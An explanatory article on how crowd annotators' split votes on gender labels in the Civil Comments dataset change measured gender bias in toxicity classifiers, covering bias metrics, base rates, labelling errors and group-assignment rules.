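# How annotator disagreement on gender labels affects measured gender bias in toxicity datasets

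## What do the gender labels record, and how is gender bias measured with them?

A toxicity classifier scores online comments by how likely readers are to find them rude or abusive, and news sites and platforms use the scores to decide which comments to hold back. An audit for gender bias compares how the classifier treats comments about women and comments about men, so the auditor needs to know whom each comment mentions. In the large public datasets, crowd annotators record this by reading each comment and ticking boxes, and they sometimes disagree. The auditor then has to decide which group, if any, a disputed comment belongs in, and that choice can change the bias score even when the classifier has not changed.

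Civil Comments is a collection of about 1.8 million online news comments that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary working on online abuse, released in 2019 with labels from crowd annotators. One comment reads, "Why would you assume that the nurses in this story were women?" According to the data description in *Conversations Toxicity Detection*, a notebook.community course page built around the dataset, none of the annotators found the comment toxic, and 80% ticked "female" when asked which genders it mentions. Its gender label for female is therefore 0.8. All its other identity labels are 0, so the remaining 20% saw no gender in the comment, rather than a different one. The annotators probably split because the comment contains the word "women" but asks why anyone assumed the nurses were women.

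Suppose an auditor puts every comment with a female label of at least 0.5 into the women's group, which then has 1,000 comments, including the nurses comment. The classifier predicts "toxic" for 120 of the other 999. The rate for women is 12.1% if the classifier also wrongly flags the nurses comment, and 12.0% if it doesn't. The bias score is this rate minus the same rate for men. If the auditor instead requires a label of at least 0.9, the nurses comment is left out of the women's group, and the classifier's prediction for it has no effect on the rate for women. One comment changes the score by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the size of the problem depends on how many other comments are counted under one threshold but not the other.

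### How Jigsaw collected the labels

The comments come from a commenting plugin, also named Civil Comments, which about 50 English-language news sites used between 2015 and 2017. When the service shut down in 2017, its owners put the public comments in an open archive, according to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. Jigsaw then had annotators rate the comments. For toxicity, they chose between "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic", and the toxicity label is the share who chose one of the first two. They saw each comment without the one it was replying to.

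Annotators also answered questions about identity. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), the paper in which Jigsaw introduced the dataset, gives the gender question as "What genders are referenced in the comment?", with the options male, female, transgender and other gender. The version on notebook.community has "mentioned" instead of "referenced" and a fifth answer, "No gender mentioned". Annotators could tick more than one gender, so the shares of annotators who ticked each one need not add up to 1. *Self-Debias* (2026), a paper on correcting biased language models, uses a Jigsaw comment whose writer asks how many women sit on school boards and adds that the local one has six women and four men. A careful annotator would tick both female and male, so such a comment could have a label of 1.0 for each.

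Searching for words like "she" and "man" would have cost Jigsaw far less than human labelling. Borkan and colleagues preferred human readers because people recognise a mention that contains none of the expected terms. Their examples are "same-sex marriage" and a phrase describing people who believe in no god. They left it to future work to measure how much better the human labels are than a word search.

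Jigsaw released the share of annotators who ticked each option, as a number from 0 to 1. Auditors can therefore see the disagreement and choose their own cut-off, but they can't tell from the share alone how many people voted. A label of 0.8 may be four annotators out of five or eight out of ten, and with five annotators a single changed vote moves the label by 0.2. For toxicity, each comment went to between 3 and 10 annotators, as VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reported, though some went to thousands because of the way Jigsaw sampled comments and checked its annotators' accuracy. The identity questions had a separate set of annotators. The dataset card, Hugging Face's *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*, lists the toxicity and identity annotator counts in separate columns, so an auditor can look up how many votes a gender label is based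 on.

In the sample row on that card, four annotators rated the comment for toxicity but none rated it for identity, so its gender columns are blank. A blank differs from a zero, which means that annotators looked for a mention of that gender and found none. Most comments in the dataset have blank identity columns. Borkan and colleagues report identity labels for 450,000 comments, and the three parts in the TensorFlow catalogue add up to 448,000, a little under a quarter of the dataset. The first release had only about 250,000. An auditor who reads blanks as zeros adds an unknown number of comments about women to the background, the pool of all comments outside the group under study.

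*Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) seems to treat comments that were never labeled for identity as if they mentioned none. It draws 200,000 comments from the full dataset and tests on 20,000 of them, counting 18,217 of those as background with "no identity mentioned". If the sample resembles the full dataset, annotators labeled only about 4,500 of the 20,000 for identity. Most of the background comments would then be unlabeled, so whether they mention an identity is unknown.

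Jigsaw used models trained on earlier rounds of identity labelling to preselect some of the comments for identity labels, because mentions of some identities are rare and paying annotators to read comments without any wastes money. Borkan and colleagues don't say how many comments were preselected. The labelled subset therefore probably contains more identity mentions than news comments in general. It may also contain more of the mentions that an early model could recognise, and fewer indirect ones like the nurses. That last point is conjecture, but if it is right, contested gender labels, those on which annotators split, are rarer in the dataset than they would be in a random sample.

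### Whose gender?

The "female" column describes the people a comment talks about, not the person who wrote or labelled it.

The data doesn't record the comment author's gender. The archive has no user ids, as the TensorFlow catalogue notes, so nobody can link a comment to a profile. Some authors state their gender in the text, but the label still records whom the comment mentions. Another sample comment begins "i'm a white woman in my late 60's", and all its annotators ticked female because it mentions a woman, in this case the author. Had she written only about her brother, the label would have been male. An audit with these labels can therefore test whether a classifier treats comments about women more harshly, but not whether it suppresses comments written by women.

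The Hugging Face card doesn't describe the annotators. Its section "Who are the annotators?" contains only a request for more information. *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, which has over 100,000 comments from discussions among Wikipedia editors, includes some demographic data on each crowd worker. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that polarisation in annotators' toxicity ratings was related to their gender in two other datasets, Kumar and DICES-990. This finding doesn't show whether men and women also differ in judging if a comment mentions a woman.

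Another limit is that the labels record which genders a comment mentions, not which it targets. For example, a comment that insults a male politician and quotes his wife mentions both a man and a woman. If annotators find it toxic, it counts as a toxic comment for both genders, even though it doesn't insult the wife.

### Gaps between groups

*Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2024) uses three kinds of gap, which one invented dataset can illustrate. In this dataset, 200 comments mention women and 200 others mention men. Annotators judged 20 of the comments mentioning women to be toxic, and 40 of those mentioning men.

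The positive prediction rate gap compares how often the classifier predicts "toxic", right or wrong:

$$P(\text{predicted toxic} \mid \text{women}) - P(\text{predicted toxic} \mid \text{men})$$

If the classifier flags 25 of the comments about women (12.5%) and 42 of those about men (21%), the gap is −8.5 percentage points. A positive gap would mean the classifier flags comments about women more often.

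The true positive rate gap compares how often the classifier is right about comments about women and comments about men within one class. If it flags 16 of the 20 toxic comments about women (80%) and 34 of the 40 about men (85%), the gap is −5 percentage points. The gap can also be computed for the non-toxic class, where being right means not flagging the comment. If the classifier is right about 171 of 180 non-toxic comments about women and 152 of 160 about men, both rates are 95% and the gap is zero. Both of these measures are statistical gaps, because they compare two different sets of comments as the auditor found them.

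To measure the causal gap, the auditor swaps the gender words in each of the 400 comments, such as "she" for "he" and "women" for "men", and runs the classifier on both versions. If the classifier flags 70 of the female versions and 66 of the male versions, the causal gap is 17.5% minus 16.5%, or +1 point. Only the gender words differ between versions, so they alone account for the gap.

In the example, the statistical gap is negative and the causal gap is positive, and the same pattern occurs with real data. When Chen and colleagues used standard training on Civil Comments for BERT, a widely used language model, its positive prediction rate had a statistical gap of −2.79 points and a causal gap of +0.89, averaged over five runs. The model flagged comments about men more often, but putting female words into a given comment made it slightly more likely to be flagged. The true positive rate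 gap, which is measured on toxic comments, also had opposite signs, at −2.77 points in the statistical version and +2.33 in the causal one.

Swapping can produce nonsense, and it leaves other hints of gender in the text unchanged. The nurses comment becomes a question about why anyone assumed that the nurses were men, which is grammatical but makes a different point because it no longer plays on a stereotype. Comments that mention both genders are also awkward, because the swap turns the women into men and the men into women at once. Chen and colleagues suspected that such comments were why some of their methods for reducing bias worked less well on Civil Comments than on a set of online biographies.

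### Why a perfect classifier can have a gap

In the invented data, a classifier that agreed with the annotators on every comment would flag 20 of 200 comments about women and 40 of 200 about men. Its positive prediction rate gap would be −10 points, further from zero than the flawed classifier's. Both of its true positive rate gaps would be zero.

The cause is the base rate, the share of comments in a group that human annotators judged toxic. Borkan and colleagues published the base rates for Civil Comments. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

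| Comments that mention | Number | Base rate | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| men | 44,484 | 15.03% | about 6,690 |
| women | 53,429 | 13.68% | about 7,310 |
| transgender people | 2,499 | 21.29% | about 530 |
| anyone or no one (all comments) | 1,804,875 | 8.00% | about 144,400 |

A perfect classifier would predict "toxic" in each group at the base rate, which is how often the annotators chose that label. Its gap would be 13.68 − 15.03 = −1.35 points between women and men, and +6.26 points between transgender people and men. The transgender group is about one-twentieth the size of either of the others, so moving a few hundred comments in or out of it could change its figures substantially, while moving the same number in or out of the women's group would barely change the figures for women.

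The same thing happens to an imperfect classifier that is equally good for both groups. Write *b* for the base rate, *t* for the share of toxic comments the classifier catches and *f* for the share of non-toxic comments it wrongly flags. Its positive prediction rate is *bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*. If *t* and *f* are the same for women and men, the gap reduces to

$$(b_{\text{women}} - b_{\text{men}})(t - f)$$

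With *t* at 80% and *f* at 5%, the published base rates produce a gap of about −1.0 point even though the classifier treats everyone the same. A gap of zero is therefore the wrong reference point unless the base rates are equal.

Chen and colleagues point this out, which is why they also report true positive rate gaps. Their training data contains 2,504 toxic and 22,465 non-toxic comments for women, and 2,123 and 15,431 for men, giving base rates of 10.0% and 12.1%. They describe the test data as similarly distributed, so a perfect classifier would have a gap of about −2.1 points. Their BERT model's gap of −2.79 is much less alarming compared with −2.1 than with zero, but base rates cannot produce its true positive rate gap of −2.77 for toxic comments.

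These base rates differ from the ones in the table, although the comments come from the same dataset. Chen and colleagues left out comments whose female and male labels were close together, which is one of several possible rules for assigning comments to a gender. They also counted a comment as toxic only if its toxicity label was above 0.5, while Jigsaw's competition included labels of exactly 0.5. The effects of these two choices cannot be separated using the published figures, but together they moved the perfect classifier's gap from −1.35 to about −2.1.

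Race audits have the same problem. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) compares 56 language models by the gap in toxic predictions between 1,000 comments that mention Black people and 1,000 that mention White people, on the reasoning that toxic classifications should be equally common in both. An accurate model would produce equal rates only if the two sets had the same share of toxic comments. A small gap also doesn't show that a model is accurate. An older Cohere model had a gap of 1.0 point but was right only 29.7% of the time. A model that labeled every comment toxic would do about as well, because 29.4% of the comments were toxic.

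### Measures that compare rankings

All the gaps above need a threshold, the score at or above which the auditor counts a comment as toxic, and Borkan and colleagues warn that the choice of threshold can change the results drastically. Their alternative, the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), uses the scores directly. It is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. The AUC is 1.0 if the classifier ranks every toxic comment above every non-toxic one and 0.5 if it does no better than chance.

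Each bias measure restricts where the two comments may be drawn from. Suppose the classifier scores two toxic comments about women at 0.7 and 0.9, and two non-toxic ones at 0.2 and 0.6. In the background, it scores the toxic comments at 0.5 and 0.8 and the non-toxic ones at 0.1 and 0.3. Each measure then compares four pairs.

| Measure | Toxic comments from | Non-toxic comments from | Value here | A low value points to |
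|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | women's group | women's group | 1.0 | poor ranking within the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | background | women's group | 0.75 | harmless comments about women wrongly flagged |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | women's group | background | 1.0 | toxic comments about women missed |

Only one pair is in the wrong order. The toxic background comment scores 0.5, and the non-toxic comment about women scores 0.6, so any threshold low enough to flag the first also flags the second. *Self-Debias* includes a real example of the kind of error BPSN AUC is meant to detect. A language model classified the harmless school-board comment as toxic, and its written reasoning gave the words "women" and "men" as reasons.

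Each AUC compares toxic with non-toxic comments, so it does not depend on how many there are of each, and a perfect classifier gets 1.0 at any base rate. However, changing which comments are in the gender group can change the AUC. If the comment scored 0.6 had a contested gender label and a stricter auditor moved it to the background, the BPSN AUC in this example would rise from 0.75 to 1.0, even though the classifier and its scores stayed the same.

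Borkan and colleagues add a measure, the average equality gap, for shifts too small to put any pair in the wrong order. For two comments of the same class, one from the background and one from the group, the gap is one half minus the probability that the background comment scores higher. It ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and 0 means no shift. In the example, the background comment scores higher in one of every four such pairs, for both toxic and non-toxic comments. Both gaps are therefore +0.25, which means the classifier tends to score comments about women higher in both classes.

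They tried the measures on Jigsaw's own classifier, the Perspective API, first with 77,000 sentences generated from templates and 50 identity words. On these sentences, "female" had a perfect BPSN AUC of 1.0 in both the versions they compared, while "gay" had 0.57 in the early version and 0.84 in the later one. Real comments gave lower values and more variation between groups. However, an auditor using real comments has only the annotators' votes to identify which ones mention gender, whereas researchers using templates know because they inserted the gender words themselves.

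Borkan and colleagues' definition of bias assumes a test set with reliable labels, an assumption they call "significant" and say does not hold in all use cases. The measures need reliable toxicity labels to sort comments into classes and reliable gender labels to sort them into groups. To address this, Borkan and colleagues use the template sentences alongside the real comments and have many annotators label each real comment. More annotators give a more precise estimate of the share who would choose a gender label, but they don't settle whether a comment with a share of 0.5 belongs in the group.

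### The data and the classifier in 2026

The labels are seven years old, and researchers still use them. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (May 2026) includes female and male among its eight identity groups. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (October 2026) had a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, classify Civil Comments for toxicity. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) used the three AUCs to test whether language models become less fair when their weights are stored at lower numerical precision to save memory. Averaged across identity groups into one figure, the AUCs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct came to 0.739 at full precision and between 0.732 and 0.739 in the compressed versions. With differences this small, it would help to know how many comments are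 in their group by one vote.

Jigsaw will run the Perspective API, the classifier that Borkan and colleagues audited, until December 31, 2026, and will not help users move to a replacement (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). Perspective had become a standard tool, and *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. The paper also describes how Jigsaw retrained the classifier without version numbers that would let users stay on a fixed version. When a well-known set of prompts was rescored, about 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went from non-toxic to toxic. Perspective's bias score could therefore change because of an unannounced change to the classifier, even if all the gender labels stayed the same.

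Hartmann and colleagues released the instrument's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets so that it can still be studied. Where a dataset has gender labels, an auditor can use the saved scores to recalculate the statistical gaps and the AUCs under any assignment rule. But the causal gap requires scores for comments with the gender words swapped, and nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to obtain new scores after December.

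## Why do annotators disagree about gender, and can better labelling help?

Annotators sometimes miss a man or woman whom a comment plainly mentions, and more careful labelling can reduce such mistakes. They also disagree because Jigsaw asks which genders a comment references without specifying whether a name, a pronoun or a word like "guys" counts as a reference. Equally careful annotators can therefore answer differently.

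Individual votes are easy to look up in *civil comments gender*, an unofficial Hugging Face copy of part of the dataset. Its preview seems to contain only comments where at least half the annotators chose one gender and far fewer chose the other, so it can provide examples of how votes split but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

### Mistakes and ambiguities

The comment "Hope they find this little girl safe, ASAP!" has a female label of only 0.6. "Girl" is unambiguous here, so the other 40% of annotators probably made a mistake, even though the comment is eight words long. Annotators can more easily miss a mention of gender in a long comment, where it may take up only a few words. For example, one long comment introduces a new pastor as "a youngish man" and has a male label of 0.6.

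Some comments imply a gender without naming it. Reyero Lobo, Daga and Alani (2022), in *Supporting Online Toxicity Detection with Knowledge Graphs*, describe a comment about gender dysphoria, a form of distress that many transgender people experience. None of its ten annotators connected it with LGBT people. Better-informed annotators would probably avoid this mistake. Another comment in the same paper is harder to label. It argues that abortion is necessary after rape, which implies women but doesn't name them, so the right label depends on whether implied people count. Annotators can also disagree about an abbreviation. In a sample comment from Jigsaw's data description, reposted as *Kaggle* (2019), the writer encourages the "LGBT community", and only 30% of annotators ticked "transgender", although the T stands for it.

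Words that can mean either men or people in general produce some of the strangest labels. These examples all come from the Hugging Face copy:

| Words in the comment | Male label |
|---|---|
| "Give a man a fish", from a proverb | 0.7 |
| "Man . . .", as an exclamation | 0.7 |
| "Straw Man", the logical fallacy | 0.6 |
| "what man can do" about the climate | 0.5 |
| a good "(wo)man", in a quotation | 0.5 (female: 0.3) |
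| "these guys", about football players | 0 |

The proverb has no single right answer, because "a man" means anyone but may make readers think of a man. The exclamation and the fallacy don't mention anybody, so most annotators were wrong about both. An auditor who requires a label of at least 0.5 would still count both comments as about men.

Masculine words used generically can make people think of men. *Man Made Language Models?* (2025) describes research in which people asked to name a celebrity named women more often after gender-neutral wording than after masculine generics. *Crossing the Gender Binary* (2026), a study of gendered words in fiction, found that neutral terms in one of its two collections became masculine 14.9% of the time and feminine 7.5%. Generic words therefore probably put more comments wrongly into the men's group than into the women's, though nobody seems to have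 counted.

Clearer instructions would settle some of these cases. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (2024) told annotators not to mark someone as masculine solely because of a generic noun such as "actor". It gave no rule for a generic "he", as in a sentence about what any judge must do, which the paper calls a trickier case.

Annotators also disagree about names and pronouns. A comment saying that Ted Stevens had nothing to do with trafficking "those girls" has a female label of 0.7 and a male label of 0.2. Ignoring the name is defensible, because the comment names a man without discussing his gender. The male label of 0.2 is harder to defend on a comment about someone who learned his low opinion of women "from his father". Perhaps the word "women" drew annotators' attention away from the men. This is a guess from a few comments, and the preview makes the pattern look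 more common than it is, because it seems to leave out comments with high labels for both genders.

Gendered insults are also ambiguous, because people use them against either gender. Barbarestani, Maks and Vossen (2025), in *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse*, count a vulgar word for the female genitals as targeting gender. If someone directs it at a man, annotators can reasonably disagree about whether the comment mentions women.

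Barbarestani and colleagues had crowd annotators and three experts, who were the authors, label Reddit comments. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On comments that both annotators in a pair thought targeted someone, kappa for gender was 0.57 among the experts and 0.42 among the crowd, compared with 0.73 and 0.58 for race. The experts had trained together and discussed the guidelines over several rounds, so carelessness is unlikely to explain all of their disagreement about gender.

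Annotators can also miss slang. None of the four who read a comment about "Nazi pansies" linked it to sexual orientation, although Reyero Lobo and colleagues class "pansy" as a homophobic slur. The annotators may have made a mistake because they didn't know the slur, or they may have known it and judged that the writer only meant "cowards".

Even unanimous labels can be wrong for an audit. One comment complains about contests to kill large fish, most of which are "female and very old", and all its annotators ticked "female". They answered Jigsaw's question correctly, since the comment references a gender, but an auditor studying comments about women would not want to include it. The same comment refers to "fisherman" several times, but its male label is 0.

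### Searching for mentions that annotators missed

Reyero Lobo and colleagues searched automatically for missed mentions in the 448,000 Civil Comments with identity labels. They assigned a comment to the gender group if at least 50% of its annotators had ticked one of the gender options. They applied the same rule to sexual orientation, religion, race and disability, and made a sixth group from comments that mentioned none of these. Disability was the smallest group, with 5,559 comments, so they drew that many from each of the others. In this balanced sample, 18,948 comments belonged to neither the gender nor the sexual-orientation group.

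The search used an ontology of gender, sex and sexual orientation, which is a structured vocabulary that links each concept to broader ones. Its 14,280 entities include over 200 slang terms and 190 pronouns. The researchers matched its terms to the words in each comment and added the broader concepts linked to each match. They then scored the comment by how much more common its concepts were in the gender and sexual-orientation groups than in the other four.

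A version of the score limited to gender and sexual-orientation concepts picked out 571 comments, and the total was 575, or 3% of the 18,948. Reyero Lobo and colleagues conclude that annotators did not correctly identify the groups mentioned in these comments.

Annotators don't necessarily miss 3% of all mentions of gender. The 575 comments include mentions of sexual orientation, and the paper doesn't give separate counts. The balanced sample also contains far more comments about disability, for example, than the full dataset does. Under the 50% rule, a comment can count as missed even when many annotators noticed the mention. In one comment containing the word "gay", four of ten annotators had ticked "homosexual", one fewer than the rule requires.

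A matching term also doesn't prove that a comment mentions the group. The search picked out "Most liberals are white hon" because "hon" can be a slur against transgender people, but here it is more likely short for "honey". It also picked out a comment calling a group of politicians unfit to serve, because "serve" was slightly more common in the gender and sexual-orientation groups. The researchers acknowledge the second example as a limitation. They don't report that anyone reread the 575 comments, so the number of real misses among them is unknown. The count of 575 could also be too low, because the search only finds terms in the ontology and gives a low score to comments that mostly discuss other topics.

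Klu and Sethi (2023), in *TIDE*, had the same problem with a different vocabulary. They compared several kinds of word search with the human labels in Civil Comments, counting a label only if more than half the annotators had chosen it. Matching whole words produced 2,511 false positives for gender and sexuality, where the search found a term but the human labels recorded no mention, and 125 false negatives. Matching parts of words, which would find "man" in "demand", produced 15,657 false positives and 34 false negatives. Some of the 2,511 may be mentions that annotators missed, since Klu and Sethi noticed incorrect labels in the dataset. Others may be words like the "man" in "straw man". Someone would have to read the comments to tell which are which.

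### Giving annotators hints

Klu and Sethi showed annotators the results of a word search rather than using the search to replace them. Its vocabulary has 15,123 terms, but only 1,046 concern gender or sexuality, and most of the rest concern race, nationality and ethnicity. They asked at least five annotators to read each of 337 comments from Civil Comments, find every word associated with an identity, and say whether it concerned race or nationality, religion, or gender and sexuality.

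One version of the task gave no hints. A second showed the words the search had matched, with a suggested category for each. The third also used the search results, but only after a step meant to remove words that didn't describe people. Klu and Sethi measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, another score that corrects for chance and is 1 when everyone agrees.

| | No hints | All matches shown | Matches filtered first |
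|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (AC1) | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Typical seconds per judgement | 82.5 | 45.5 | 64 |
| Judgements needed | 2,623 | 1,981 | 1,905 |

Hints made labelling faster and much more consistent, but it is less clear that they made it more accurate. Annotators who see the same suggestion may accept it, and would then agree even when it is wrong. For example, a hint on the word "man" in "straw man" could lead annotators who would otherwise have disagreed to all make the same mistake. Klu and Sethi compared the labels made with hints to those made without, and found a close match, with a score of 87% for the unfiltered hints. But annotators had agreed least on the labels made without hints, so those labels are a weak standard of accuracy. Klu and Sethi also warn that such help could bias annotators.

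The 337 comments were also chosen partly to bring out differences between the search methods, so an agreement of 0.40 may not be typical of Civil Comments. Annotators never had to choose between male and female, and they could agree that a comment contained a gendered word but disagree about which genders it mentioned.

Klu and Sethi's instructions removed some ambiguity by specifying that "man" and "woman" counted as identity words, while pronouns and gendered names such as "Donald" and "Margaret" did not. This makes labels easier to reproduce, but a comment that refers to a woman only as "she" then counts as having no gendered identity word. An audit following this rule would leave out such comments, even though a classifier might treat them differently from comments about "he".

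### Predicting gender with a trained model

Another option is to train a model on human labels and use it on comments that annotators never saw. Most of Civil Comments has no identity labels, so the potential gain is large. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) combined the two approaches, using the dataset's identity labels and models that detect identity mentions to find comments about African American and LGBTQ people.

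*Targeted Identity Group Prediction in Hate Speech Corpora* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) tested how well such models work on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which has about 50,000 comments from Reddit, YouTube and Twitter. Annotators said whether each comment was "directed at or about" people based on gender, race or another identity. Those who chose gender then picked women, men or other options. The question covers supportive comments as well as hateful ones, so it is close to Jigsaw's.

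The annotators agreed fairly well on whether gender was involved. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.71 for gender, compared with 0.80 for religion and 0.34 for age. Sachdeva and colleagues don't give separate figures for women and men.

Their best model was trained on the share of annotators who chose each group and tested against the majority vote. Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are right) and recall (the share of real cases it finds), was between 0.7 and 0.85 for gender as a whole. The score was about 0.65 for women and lower for men. If precision and recall were both 0.65, the model would miss 35 of every 100 comments about women, and 35 of every 100 comments it labelled as about women would be wrong. For the broad identity groups, the model generally missed real cases more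 often than it raised false alarms.

The model did much better when the text named its target. Its F1 for gender was 0.95 on HateCheck, a set of artificial test sentences that usually name the group, but 0.64 on posts from the social media platform Gab. A model like this could therefore label the easy comments cheaply but would struggle with many of the comments that also divide annotators.

### Language models as labellers

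Large language models can label gender without special training, but much of the published evidence comes from models that are now well behind the best. In *Something Just Like TRuST*, Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025) had models choose a text's target from 24 options, including "woman", "man" and "no target". GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.70 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.67, while BERT, a much smaller and older model trained on their data, had 0.72. Their six student annotators had an alpha of 0.66 after three rounds of training. The test set contained only 38 texts targeting women and 9 targeting men, so these scores are weak evidence about gender in particular.

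The results look better when the task is simpler. *Gender Attribution in Causal Beliefs* (Shi and Morstatter, 2026) studied tweets that give a cause for something, such as one blaming the writer's mother for trust issues. GPT-4o labelled the cause in each tweet as male, female or neither. Three people then judged each tweet in a sample of 100 labelled male and 100 labelled female. The majority agreed with GPT-4o on 91% of the male labels and 93% of the female ones.

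These figures measure precision but not recall, because nobody checked the tweets that GPT-4o had labelled as neither. If it had missed half the women in the data, its precision could still have been 93%. Phrases like "my mom" are also much easier to label than whole news comments with generic words, several people and indirect references.

People don't always agree on longer texts either. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026), two people identified the main character's gender in 160 texts written by language models in several languages. They agreed on 83%, with a kappa of 0.73. When the researchers added GPT-4o-mini's answers, agreement among the three was 0.60 on a related measure, which suggests the model disagreed with each person more often than the two people disagreed with each other.

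A more capable model would probably make fewer mistakes, but the kind of mistake also matters. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random errors, which don't push labels in any consistent direction, from systematic ones, such as a model doing worse on texts about a particular group. An annotator who clicks the wrong box makes a random error, but a model that always reads "man" as male makes a systematic one, which won't average out over repeated runs or more comments. Using several models may help if their errors differ. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found persistent disagreement even among leading models and warns that a study's results can depend on which model labels the data.

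Some evidence suggests that language models make systematic errors about women. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) gave four models hateful sentences that differed only in the group they named. DeepSeek missed the hate 4.4 percentage points more often when the target was women than in matched cases, and Hy4 missed it 8.3 points more often. GLM's excess was 1.6 points, and MiniMax's was 0.6 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

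In 54 cases, a model failed to flag a hateful sentence about women but correctly flagged the same sentence about the other groups. In 35 of these, the model's explanation was that the sentence did not target a group or was a personal remark. The models were classifying hate speech, and might have correctly identified the gender mentioned if asked. But their explanations make it plausible that a model asked which group a comment targets would leave out women more often than other groups.

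Refusals are another possible source of systematic error. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), a study of language models that infer people's demographic group from their names, notes that results are biased if a model's refusals are related to the outcome under study. In a toxicity dataset, a model might refuse to label the most abusive comments, which would make the comments without gender labels more toxic than the rest.

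### Do gender labels fail more often on toxic comments?

Whether the errors are more common in toxic comments matters most for a bias score. If annotators miss mentions of women more often in toxic comments than in harmless ones, the measured base rate of toxicity for the women's group is too low. Nobody appears to have published this comparison for the gender labels in Civil Comments.

Annotators might disagree about gender either more or less often in toxic comments than in non-toxic ones. Toxic comments may contain more insults and slurs, which annotators can miss or interpret differently. But an openly sexist comment may also say "women" several times, which makes the mention hard to overlook.

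The closest evidence about human annotators comes from *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021). Three annotators labelled the group that each hateful tweet targeted, and 86 tweets had no majority label. For 83 of them, one annotator had answered that the tweet targeted no group, which the guidelines did not allow. Annotators therefore do leave out targets in hateful text. But the study reports these labels only for hateful tweets, so it can't show whether annotators omit targets more often in hateful tweets than in others. The targets included religions and races as well as genders.

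*Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) compared annotator disagreement on hateful and harmless posts. Posts that named a social group generally caused more disagreement, but annotators tended to agree on hateful posts that named one. They were judging whether a post was hateful, not whom it mentioned, so disagreement about gender labels might not follow the same pattern.

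The results on hateful sentences about women suggest that language models make more errors on toxic text. DeepSeek and Hy4 missed more of the hate against women but made no extra errors on harmless sentences about women. If models made the same errors when labelling gender, they would miss mentions of women mainly in toxic comments, but nobody has shown that this happens.

As a first check, a researcher could use the votes already in Civil Comments to compare how often gender labels are contested among toxic and non-toxic comments of similar length. This check would miss errors that all the annotators shared, like those on the gender dysphoria comment, because its label of 0 looks the same as a correct one. Finding those errors would require rereading both toxic and non-toxic comments with a gender label of 0.

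## How are split votes turned into gender groups?

Jigsaw published each gender's share of the votes and left the grouping to auditors. An auditor therefore needs an assignment rule, which sets how large a share puts a comment in a gender group and what to do with a comment that mentions both women and men.

One common rule puts a comment in a gender's group if at least half its annotators ticked that gender. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks that test models on data unlike their training data, uses a similar rule in its version of Civil Comments. It takes the share of annotators who ticked each of eight identities, including male and female, and converts it to yes or no by majority vote. Each identity is decided separately, so a comment can be in both the men's and the women's group, or in no group. The phrase "majority vote" does not make clear how ties are treated, because five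 votes out of ten are half but not a majority.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues merged the genders into one group. Their code, hosted by Community Data Science, puts a comment in this group if its male, female, transgender or other-gender share is at least 0.5. The function that checks this is named "gt.0.5", presumably for "greater than 0.5", but it also accepts exactly 0.5. Copying the rule from the function's name would therefore leave out comments with a tied vote.

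Another option is to assign each comment to the gender with the higher share. Chen and colleagues do this, but they keep only comments whose female and male shares differ by more than 0.5. They say this is to separate the two genders more clearly.

The table applies these rules to five invented comments. Where it lists no male votes, there were none.

| Votes | At least half | Any gender at least half, merged | Higher share | Higher share by more than 0.5 |
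|---|---|---|---|---|
| female 10/10, male 10/10 | women and men | gender group | no group (tie) | dropped |
| female 6/10 | women | gender group | women | women |
| female 5/10 | women | gender group | women | dropped |
| female 9/10, male 5/10 | women and men | gender group | women | dropped |
| female 1/4 | background | background | women | dropped |

Only the comment with 6 female votes out of 10 falls into a gender group under every rule. The margin rule drops the 5/10 comment because its difference of exactly 0.5 is too small. The higher-share rule puts the 1/4 comment in the women's group on a single vote because nobody voted for male, which is why that rule needs a minimum.

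Comments in the background still affect the audit because several bias measures compare a gender group with the background, while dropped comments do not affect any measure. Chen and colleagues also applied their rule to the training data, so their classifiers never learned from the dropped comments. If two auditors filter the data differently and then train their own classifiers, their bias scores can differ because both the classifiers and the groups differ.

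### Comments that mention both women and men

Chen and colleagues say their filter selects comments with "high annotator agreement" on gender. But it drops the comment that all ten annotators labeled as mentioning both genders, and keeps the one on which they split six to four.

The margin rule drops every comment that the at-least-half rule puts in both groups, however strongly the annotators agreed, because female and male shares that are both between 0.5 and 1 can differ by at most 0.5. It would drop the comment about six women and four men on a school board if all its annotators ticked both genders. It would keep the comment about a missing little girl, which has a female label of 0.6, if nobody ticked male.

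Such joint mentions are common. *Your fairness may vary* (Baldini, Wei and colleagues, 2021) examines how fairly more than a dozen language models classify toxic text. It reports that 40% of the men's group in its Civil Comments test data was also in the women's group.

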